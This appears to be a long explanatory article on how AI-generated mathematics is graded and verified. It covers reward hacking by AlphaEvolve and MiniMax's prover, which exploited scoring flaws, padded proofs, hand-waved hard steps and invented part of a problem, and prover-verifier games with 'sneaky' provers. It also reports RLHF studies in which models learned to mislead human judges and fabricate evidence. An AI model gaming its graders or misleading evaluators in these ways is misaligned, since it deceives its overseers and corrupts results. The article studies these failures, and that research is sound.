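A verifier called xVerify did much better. It gives its verdict directly, whereas the fine-tuned verifier first writes out reasoning, which a misleading answer can steer. In the main tests, no kind of trick fooled the 3-billion-parameter version more than 1.1 per cent of the time. A half-billion-parameter version did at least as well, so size probably doesn't explain the result. When Huang and colleagues used the larger version in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout. That was a single run of about 550 steps, though, and a stronger model might still find a trick that works.

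### Programs that score a construction

Some problems have no answer key because nobody knows the best answer, but a program can still score proposed answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on such problems. A language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of spheres. An evaluator scores the objects they find, and the model then writes variations on the better programs. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36.

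Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring. In their first experiment, AlphaEvolve proposed functions, and the evaluator estimated their integrals numerically. The system always ended up with a highly irregular function whose estimated integral gave it an impossibly high score. Suppose, for illustration, that a program estimates an integral from a function's values at multiples of 0.01. The function sin²(100π*x*) is zero at all those points, so the estimate is zero, although the function's true average is one half. If the score divides by that estimate, the search can make the score arbitrarily large. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes.

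Another loophole came from a geometric error in the evaluator. The problem was to find, for each density of edges in a large graph, the lowest possible density of triangles. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the curve can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much area as possible and scored better than the true optimum.

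The researchers noticed the error because Alexander Razborov had already proved what the optimum is. On an open problem, the same score might have looked like a discovery. They repaired the evaluator using the facts that the true curve never falls as the edge density grows and that its slope is never more than 3. From each point, the new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measures the area below all these lines. The true curve can't rise above any of them, so no choice of graphs can beat the optimum. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution.

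In other problems, Georgiev and colleagues closed loopholes in advance. When they searched for seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a box, because rounding errors could otherwise let nearly parallel cylinders pass the check.

In such problems, mathematicians can check a construction exactly after the search. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The computed overlaps were tiny but not exactly zero, so a separate mathematical argument had to show that an exact arrangement exists. Proving a general theorem takes more than checking one construction. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, treats its constructions as conjectures or proof sketches and leaves the proofs to people.

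### Rewards that carry no information

Some models score higher even after training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues reported this in 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Random rewards clearly raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, as did rewards for wrong answers. The same rewards did little for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered its accuracy.

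This is surprising because a coin toss favours no response over any other, so in the simplest form of reinforcement learning the random updates cancel out on average. Some experiments fit this expectation. In the study where a model still learned well after researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, it learned nothing when they flipped 50 per cent, which leaves no information in the rewards.

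One explanation for the gains is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Alibaba had trained the model on data that included MATH-500 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by comparing MATH-500 with LiveMathBench, a benchmark it treats as uncontaminated. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only marginally, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This small gain may come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to format, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), so an unusual prompt can give them a low starting score that almost any training would raise.

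*Exploration vs Exploitation* also points to the training algorithm. Many algorithms clip their updates, which limits how far one step can change a response's probability. With clipping, the updates from random rewards no longer have to cancel out, and the paper finds that they mainly change how varied the model's responses are. Less variety can raise or lower accuracy. If a model gets a problem right in 60 per cent of attempts and then starts always giving its most common answer, its accuracy on that problem rises to 100 per cent, but accuracy falls to zero if the most common answer is wrong.

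*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that memorized questions are not the full explanation. It gave random rewards to a version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, using meaningless sequences of tokens in place of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequence came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper concludes that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

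These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably differs between models. A rising benchmark score does not show that a model learned from the reward. To test whether it did, a developer can train a second copy of the original model with random rewards and compare the two trained copies on problems written after the original model's training data was collected.

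## Language models as graders of written proofs

Training runs produce too many written proofs for people to grade, so developers have a second language model grade them and use its scores as the reward.

### How a model marks a proof

The grader's prompt contains instructions, the problem and the submitted proof. It may also contain a reference solution and a rubric, which lists how many points each step is worth. The grader writes an analysis that ends in a mark, and a program copies the mark from the text. Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same grader can give the same proof different marks on different runs.

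*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues) includes a seven-point rubric for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). In the main case, a polynomial of degree *n* has *n* distinct, nonzero real roots, and dividing out any one root leaves a polynomial with a zero coefficient. The task is to show that this is impossible. One point is for reducing the problem to this case. Two are for noticing that the *n* quotients have only *n* − 2 possible places for a zero coefficient, so two quotients have one in the same place. Two more are for deducing that dividing out both of the corresponding roots leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row. The last two are for the lemma that a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row cannot have only real, distinct roots.

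The lemma needs an argument. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a polynomial has a root between any two roots of the polynomial, so if the roots are all real and distinct, the same is true of every derivative. But if we differentiate until the two zero coefficients come last, we get a polynomial with a double root at 0. A submission whose only argument is "by Rolle's theorem, this is impossible" has the right theorem and the right conclusion, but earns no credit under the rubric. A grader that looks for the expected words may still award both points. A grader that has the missing argument available, perhaps from the reference solution, may also fill it in and fail to flag the omission.

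Ma and colleagues tested language-model graders on 435 AI-written solutions that experts had marked. Rubrics improved every grader, while reference solutions helped only some. The best setup used both and combined several readings of each solution. Its scores differed from the experts' marks by an average of 0.93 points out of seven.

### MiniMax's run with a single grader

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how training against such a grader can fail. While developing its M2 series of models, the Chinese company MiniMax trained a model to write olympiad proofs, using one grader and a rubric to supply the reward. The training metrics looked healthy for several hundred iterations.

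MiniMax later compared the training marks with those of an independent scorer. *MaxProof*, a shorter account on the company's website, reports that the share of solutions given at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 by the independent scorer rose from 2.9 to 8.0 per cent. Over the same run, the proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10 to 90 per cent. By the end, 70 to 80 per cent of proofs had the same numbered headings and a "Verification" section, even where these made no sense. Phrases like "it can be shown" began to replace the hard part of the argument.

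Causal Goodhart is hard to spot from the reward alone because longer proofs with clear headings are not bad in themselves, and a model that learned to justify more steps would also write more. MiniMax now tracks nine signals during training, including length, repeated openings, hand-waving phrases and the gap between training and evaluation scores.

The developers also had a second grader mark 30 proofs that had received perfect marks in training, using the same reference solutions and rubrics. It judged 17 per cent correct, 50 per cent partly correct and 33 per cent incorrect. Its average mark was 0.55, compared with 0.99 in training. These figures look much worse than the 8.0 per cent partly because they cover only proofs with perfect training marks, and partly because a half-correct proof does not count towards the 8.0 per cent.

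The training grader gave full marks to one of these proofs even though the model had invented part of the problem. The task was to determine whether tiles of a certain shape could cover every square of a floor equally often, for floors of 2004 by 2006 and 2005 by 2006 squares. The shape was shown in a figure missing from the prompt. The model inferred that the two floors should have different answers, concluded that only a two-by-two square tile would make them differ, and solved the problem for that tile. It ruled out the other shapes as "checked via dual-colorings and system analysis" but showed no analysis.

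### When the second grader is wrong too

Chen and colleagues call the second grader an "expert judge", but they say they prompted it, so it was probably a language model. They print four of its verdicts, and two contain plain mathematical errors.

One is about a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which six boxes in a row start with one coin each. One move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next box. The other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The task is to determine whether these moves can leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last box and none in the others. The trained model answered yes because it had found no obstruction, which is not a proof. The second grader gave this solution a score of 0.05 and stated that the answer is no, citing an invariant that requires 2⁵ to equal −1 modulo 2011.

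But 2⁵ is 32, and the answer is yes. The right moves can put far more coins than needed in the fourth box and empty all the others. Each swapping move then removes one coin from the fourth box and changes nothing else, because the two boxes it swaps are empty. When a quarter of the target number is left, moving the coins along two boxes doubles their number twice and puts the exact target in the last box.

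The other error concerns the trained model's claim, made without a real argument, that no odd square from 9 upwards has the form (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1) for whole numbers *x* and *y* above 1. The second grader objected that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but that fraction equals 8, and the model was right about 9. The claim is false because 225 = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

Chen and colleagues repeat both mistakes in their discussion. Both proofs still deserved low marks, because each lacks an argument for its main claim. The training grader was clearly far too generous, but we should treat the exact percentages with caution. They come from a grader that can give false reasons even when its marks are fair.

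### Taking the lowest of several marks

For its next model, M3, MiniMax designed the reward to accept as few invalid proofs as possible, even if it rejected more valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof usually wastes one attempt among many, but accepting an invalid one trains the model to repeat the error.

The new system has four layers. A program gives zero to submissions that are empty, repetitive or too long. A language model rewrites the others in a common format and removes stock openings, headings and verification sections. Two graders then mark the result with a rubric, and a third marks it by looking for errors without a rubric. The reward is the lowest of the three marks. The rewriting layer could cause errors, because a model that tidies up a proof may also repair it, as some Lean translators do.

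Using the lowest of several marks reduces the share of invalid proofs that are accepted. The judge described earlier accepts 0.6 per cent of invalid proofs, because 1 per cent are deceptive and it accepts 60 per cent of those. Requiring five independent readings to accept a proof cuts this to 0.08 per cent. However, the judge accepts a valid proof 90 per cent of the time on a single reading, so a valid proof passes all five only 59 per cent of the time. Adding more readings doesn't help if none of the graders can detect the flaw.

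MiniMax does not say how many valid proofs its system rejects. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this for a similar rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, using 1,000 olympiad solutions marked by people. Their grader reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if it finds an error in any reading. Compared with a single reading, this raised the share of wrong proofs that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini caught from about 66 to 82 per cent, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 92 to 85 per cent. In a separate comparison, majority voting made almost no difference.

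The researchers reviewed 20 of the "valid" proofs it rejected and found critical errors in 10 that the human markers had missed. Six more had minor errors, and the objections to the other 4 were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A strict rule therefore does much less harm with a strong grader than with a weak one.

A grader's strictness also affects how a model writes. M3's solutions to the more routine olympiad problems rely on exhaustive case analysis and miss the idea that would shorten them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours the arguments that are easiest to defend.

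### What the olympiad results show

MiniMax also gave M3 a search procedure for use after training. The model writes 32 proofs of a problem, grades each four times and keeps the lowest mark. It then repairs or rewrites promising proofs for up to ten rounds, stopping early once two proofs have full marks, since a single one could contain an error that the grading missed. Finally, the model compares proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament to choose its answer.

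This raised M3's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USAMO. Both new scores are high enough for a human gold medal, though 35 was exactly the cutoff at the IMO. An expert review found that all nine solutions with full marks were complete and correct, but one contains a minor error. The solution to the first IMO problem says that, in a triangle of six grid points, any three points in a line lie on one particular side, when in fact each side contains three. The error doesn't affect the proof, which needs only that no line in a different direction from the sides contains three of the points.

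These results are good evidence that the search works, but they don't isolate the effect of the four layers, because both scores in each comparison come from the same trained model. MiniMax gives no figure for M3 comparable to the rise from 2.9 to 8.0 per cent, so we don't know how much the new reward reduced accepted errors in training.

The search also lost points because of its own graders. On one USAMO problem, it found a proof worth six points, but in the tournament the model chose a two-point proof for its style. On another, the best proof stayed at six points in every round because the grader, in one reading, marked a step as insufficiently justified.

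### Checking the grader's criticisms

When DeepSeek trained its own grader, it tried to prevent false objections like those to the coin and odd-square proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a grader that works without a reference solution and gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. In training, if an expert's mark is *s* and the grader's is *s*′, the grader's reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. The grader can therefore get the full reward for giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it invents the flaw.

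DeepSeek added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws the grader reports in a proof exist and justify its mark. DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier on expert ratings of some of the grader's analyses, then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed equally accurate. The rise may be partly due to the grader learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are better.

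Checking criticisms exposes invented flaws but does little to catch flaws the grader misses, so DeepSeek also uses repeated readings. When it labels new proofs to retrain the grader, it uses the lowest mark from many readings, provided the meta-verifier confirms the criticisms in enough of the readings that gave that mark. If no reading finds a real flaw, it labels the proof correct. Compared with MiniMax's rule, this should save more of the valid proofs that a grader wrongly faults.

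In DeepSeek's most compute-intensive search, a proof has to pass 64 readings. If each reading has a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 per cent. But if each reading also has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false objection to a valid proof, that proof passes all 64 only 53 per cent of the time. Readings by the same model are not independent, so both kinds of error are likely to cluster on particular proofs.

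The model that writes the proofs also has to mark its own work. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward is

0.76 × (grader's mark) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if it agrees with the grader's mark and the meta-verifier approves it. When a proof is worthless, the model can receive 0.24 for honestly marking it 0, but receives nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The reward therefore favors honesty when the grader detects the flaw. If the grader misses it and gives full marks, the model can receive 1 by claiming the proof is perfect, but only 0.76 by admitting the flaw.

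Experts who marked DeepSeek's final proofs found that it had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed the 64 readings, and on the others the model usually identified the real gaps itself, so it rarely accepted a flawed proof on these contests. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits a later system, Aletheia, with extending a similar loop of writing, checking and revising from olympiads to research mathematics.

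### Training a grader against deception

A grader can also learn from proofs that another model writes to fool it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a game between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker verifier. They proved that the game leads to useless solutions if the prover moves first. If the verifier moves first, it has to commit to a way of checking that withstands the most deceptive prover.

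In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained language models to write and check solutions to school arithmetic problems. In each round, a small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" prover and with incorrect ones when it played the "sneaky" prover. The next round's verifier trained on solutions from both roles.

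Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to get past the verifier. They made subtler mistakes, such as turning a single sentence into the wrong equation. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes, although Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that they had chosen poor training settings. This result is a concern for systems like MiniMax's and DeepSeek's, in which the same model writes and checks proofs.

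These experiments counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. The verifier therefore learned to accept solutions that reached the right answer by an invalid argument, just as answer matching does. To extend the game to proofs, developers would need reliable labels for whole arguments, which they lack.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get answers right, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their test with small models, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time alone and 56.9 per cent with the translator. Their version of the original game reached 22.3 per cent. They did not test whether people find the translated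 solutions easier to check.

### How often graders are wrong

Measured error rates depend heavily on the prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues had one small model grade the same 204 competition proofs using three different prompts. With the most lenient prompt, only 18 per cent of the proofs the model accepted were correct. With the strictest, 58 per cent of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected 13 per cent of the correct proofs, compared with almost none under the lenient prompt.

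Training the grader made it less sensitive to the prompt and better at judging proofs, but barely changed how often the solutions it accepted had the right final answer. It did become much stricter on these problems, accepting only 17 per cent of the solutions with right answers, compared with 67 per cent before training.

A benchmark can also make a poor grader look good. On one public set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that accepts a proof if it contains a dividing line of three hyphens, unless the problem mentions a triangle. The rule was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the better models often separated sections with hyphens.

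They also had GPT-5 mark 48 proofs of two very hard USAMO problems, all written by a weaker model and all wrong. GPT-5 accepted seven, which makes its accuracy 85 per cent. It still accepted wrong proofs when it was given a reference solution, and when the verdict was a majority vote over five readings. If one proof in 20 had been valid and GPT-5 had accepted all the valid ones, about three quarters of the proofs it accepted would still have been wrong. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer graders are probably better, but they also have to mark more sophisticated proofs.

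Human labels limit how well such tests can measure strong graders, since the labels contain errors too. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, avoid most of this problem by using formal proofs, which Lean can check. Their benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and an incorrect one. The incorrect proofs fall into five equal groups:

- proofs with one small change, such as a wrong variable
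- faulty proofs with comments that defend the faulty step
- Python code in place of a Lean proof
- proofs with typical mistakes of language models, such as misapplied tactics
- long, impressive-looking proofs that fail

A grader gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8 per cent, but it had helped create the incorrect proofs, so its score may not carry over to other errors. Two models trained as judges recognized the Python code in at least 96 per cent of pairs but scored 2 per cent or less on the long faulty proofs. Models trained to write Lean proofs did worst overall. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover mostly picked whichever proof came first, choosing the correct proof 95 per cent of the time when it was first and 10 per cent when it was second.

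Ulusan and colleagues want language-model graders to give partial credit to Lean proofs that fail near the end, because a model learns nothing from a plain pass or fail on problems it never solves. This is much safer than using a language model to decide whether a proof is valid. As long as Lean still makes the final decision, a grader's mistakes can misdirect training but cannot get a failed proof accepted.

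## Human acceptance as a signal

Developers judge language-model graders by how well they agree with human experts, but experts also accept some invalid proofs. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly objected to some olympiad proofs that experts had accepted.

Journal refereeing is also less thorough than outsiders tend to think. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) cites interviews with editors of leading journals, who judge a paper's importance first and have someone check its correctness later. That check is not guaranteed to find every error. The American Mathematical Society holds authors, not journals, primarily responsible for correctness.

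### How accepted errors come to light

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) recall in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*.

Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set such a region aside, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map, and then tried to free a colour for the missing region. To do this, he swapped the two colours throughout a connected chain of, say, red and green regions. When the missing region had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap is valid alone, but Heawood found a map on which making both gives two adjacent regions the same colour.

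The four-colour theorem is true, so nobody could have exposed the error in Kempe's proof by finding a map that needs five colours. Someone had to find the gap by reading the argument closely. When an accepted theorem is false, a counterexample can also expose the error, though the dispute may still take time to settle.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, discovered errors in two of his own papers years after publication. The main result of one, published in 1991, was false. Carlos Simpson circulated an argument against it in 1998, but Voevodsky later wrote that he had remained sure of the result until 2013. The other paper relied on a key lemma that was wrong. As Fukui recounts, Voevodsky thought such errors survive because people rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. He concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale,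 and spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture knew they had not checked everything. The proof had some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation, and the referees stopped when they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales started a project to formalize the whole proof. His team finished in August 2014, nine years after the journal had published the original.

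A human still had to check whether the formal theorem matched the Kepler conjecture. Under the theorem, the density of a packing within a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* can depend on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, list this as a mismatch, because the intended statement has a single constant for all packings. But the theorem is strong enough, because the Kepler conjecture concerns the density as *r* grows without limit, and *c*/*r* then goes to zero for each packing.

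### The thesis of 1979

De Millo and colleagues argued against a plan to make software reliable by proving programs correct. In their view, a proof is a message and does not settle a theorem by itself. The author first tries it out on colleagues, then circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, the community regards the theorem as established. Proofs of program correctness are so long and tedious, they argued, that nobody would read them this way, and people would have to believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith".

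One of their examples shows how this process works and how weak it can be. An American and a Japanese team of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third team then produced a proof supporting the American result, and the Japanese team withdrew to think again. A sound proof checker could not have accepted both results unless the axioms were inconsistent, so trying to formalize both proofs would have led to the error.

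Using a theorem is also a poor test of its proof. If a theorem is false, its consequences may eventually contradict something known. But a true theorem with a bad proof, like Kempe's or Dehn's, will never cause a contradiction, however many people use it.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he says the 1979 paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about program verification. He objects that the paper compared a reasonable approach to engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

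Formal mathematics has since developed its own social process. Lean users generalize, simplify and reuse each other's lemmas every day, often without reading the proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, and a four-page note. Other people could check and shorten the proof without following the argument. Fukui reports that dozens of people rebuilt it within a day, and that two Lean organizations certified both the statement and the proof. Five days after the release, someone posted a version about 150 times shorter.

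People come to believe theorems through a social process, as the 1979 paper argued. But the paper was wrong that a proof nobody reads can only be taken on blind faith, because the people who rebuilt Alpöge's proof had good reasons to believe the theorem.

### The argument restated in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton returned to their thesis after OpenAI released its 722 papers. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), they call the release industrial pollution of mathematics and raise three objections to machine-checked proofs, which they label specification, regress and utility.

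The objection about specification concerns truth, because a proof can be flawless and still prove the wrong statement, as many of the misformalized Erdős problems show. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. Euler never excluded shapes such as a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, or a cube with a cubical cavity, for which it is 4. Mathematicians needed another century to find a good definition of a polyhedron. But this was a failure of informal mathematics. A proof assistant would have required a definition at the start, and if that definition had included the picture frame, a sound kernel would have rejected every proof of the formula.

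They go too far when they predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample.

Kallel and El Louadi defend the related claim that no machine can check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. A mechanical check would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to compare that version with the question. This shows that no formal proof can settle whether the statement matches the question, but not that only people can make the comparison. A language model can also compare two texts informally, though it can make mistakes, as people can.

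Another objection about truth is that somebody has to check the checker, which starts a regress. Lean's kernel had soundness bugs in 2026, and an undetected one could in principle affect everything built on a faulty result. But DeMillo and Lipton wrongly include the AI system's reasoning among the things a reader has to trust, when the kernel checks the finished proof however the system found it. They also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with the official kernel, although the two had different bugs. And they cite OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence that the automated pipeline is fragile, but those papers had no Lean code. Human refereeing faces the same regress, and a journal can't rerun a referee's reading with the oversight corrected, the way anyone can run an old Lean proof through a repaired kernel.

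The objection about utility is that the proof, even if correct, may be of little use if nobody can read it, because it conveys only a single bit, verified or not verified. This is a serious complaint if the goal is understanding, but one bit about truth can be valuable. The 1979 paper mentions Michael Rabin's fast test for prime numbers, which has a tiny chance of passing a number that isn't prime. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a version of the test that tries every base up to 2(ln *n*)², where *n* is the number being tested, never makes this mistake. Alpöge's proof covers the form of the hypothesis this requires, so people can now rely on that version without understanding why the hypothesis holds.

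DeMillo and Lipton are most persuasive about readers' limited attention. AI systems can produce papers much faster than people can read them. If the specialists in a field can spare a total of 100 hours a month and a careful check takes 20, they can check five results a month, however many arrive.

Kallel and El Louadi compare two results to show how much acceptance depends on finding the right readers. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a short, human-checked version the same day, and other mathematicians soon accepted it. OpenAI's August counterexample to Connes's conjecture came with a complete Lean proof, but people were still arguing about it four weeks later. Few people know both operator algebras and Lean well enough to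 judge it. A critique that appeared within a day also seemed to be machine-generated, so specialists had to spend time on both the objection and the result.

### When authors optimize for approval

DeMillo and Lipton propose testing AI developers by having them choose one theorem, submit an abstract to an AMS meeting and send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. This would save readers' time and put the developer's reputation at risk. But as a test of validity, it rewards skill at persuading an audience, and a wrong proof can be persuasive.

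Honest mistakes tend to occur where the mathematics is hard or the author was in a hurry, and experienced referees know to look there. But if someone tries many versions of a proof and keeps the one that readers like best, any remaining error is probably in a place where readers don't look. Fluent writing and correct terminology also become less informative, because an author no longer needs to understand the subject to produce them.

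Resubmitting a flawed paper to a new referee works much like repeated sampling. Suppose each referee independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw. An author who submits the paper to up to five journals without fixing the flaw will get it accepted with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

Human authors already optimize for publications and citations. WashU Department of Mathematics' *The Measurement Trap* describes mathematicians who split one result into several papers or join groups whose members cite each other. This makes the literature longer, but not necessarily less correct. The need to publish also forces people to finish their proofs.

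Referees can protect themselves by considering how often similar claims have been right. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The referee declined to check it for errors, saying that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden error and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The referee suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. When Fukui did so with the help of AI systems, the last step turned out to depend on a claim the manuscript had not proved. Rejecting papers this way saves time, but it will also turn away the rare outsider whose proof is correct.

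### Experiments on approval

Nobody seems to have trained a model on mathematicians' approval of research proofs and then measured how many errors the mathematicians missed. The closest experiments use other tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

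For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their human judges mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

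People approved more outputs after training, but the share of outputs that were correct barely rose. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and made their arguments more consistent. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, even though the models had never seen those tests.

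In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. In the reading task, it cut the texts so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model did not receive the text at all. When they repeated the general-preference experiment with the full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the study with human judges. They accept the general worry that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, but think the original figures are probably much too high for ordinary training.

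This makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, but perhaps more relevant to hard mathematics. A model that can't see the text can't learn to be right, so it can only raise its reward by being more convincing. A model working on a theorem it can't prove is in a similar position.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found that rewarding persuasion encourages fabrication. Two small models were trained to change a listener's beliefs on topics such as old court cases. When the listener was stubborn, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six.

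Even without such training, the way a model presents its answer affects whether people accept it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of errors among AI answers that people judged. People accepted more answers, including many wrong ones, when they could read the AI system's reasoning or its explanation. The share of errors was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. For mathematics, this suggests asking a model to defend its proof and also to list the proof's weakest steps.

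### Do mathematicians catch errors in AI-written proofs?

The best evidence comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved without publishing the solutions. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai* from the Harvard Department of Mathematics.

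For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions from four AI systems. Each solution had two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. The referees often found that a solution worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Such a proof could easily mislead a referee who judges care by the amount of detail.

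*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) combined these referees' reports on 16 of the solutions, excluding those from the system that made the most mistakes, and counted 24 distinct errors in 13 flawed proofs. The count can't include errors that every referee missed, so we don't know how many of those there were. The referees also worked under unusually good conditions. The organizers chose them for their knowledge of each problem, brought them together for two days, and limited the solutions to 12 pages, whereas an ordinary referee may have a much longer paper to check and nobody to ask.

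Human experts can be better than language models at noticing unstated assumptions. One proof in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, uses an argument about the dual of a graph drawn in the plane that works only if the graph is connected. A human expert took off half the marks because the proof left out this condition, but language-model graders did not penalize the omission properly.

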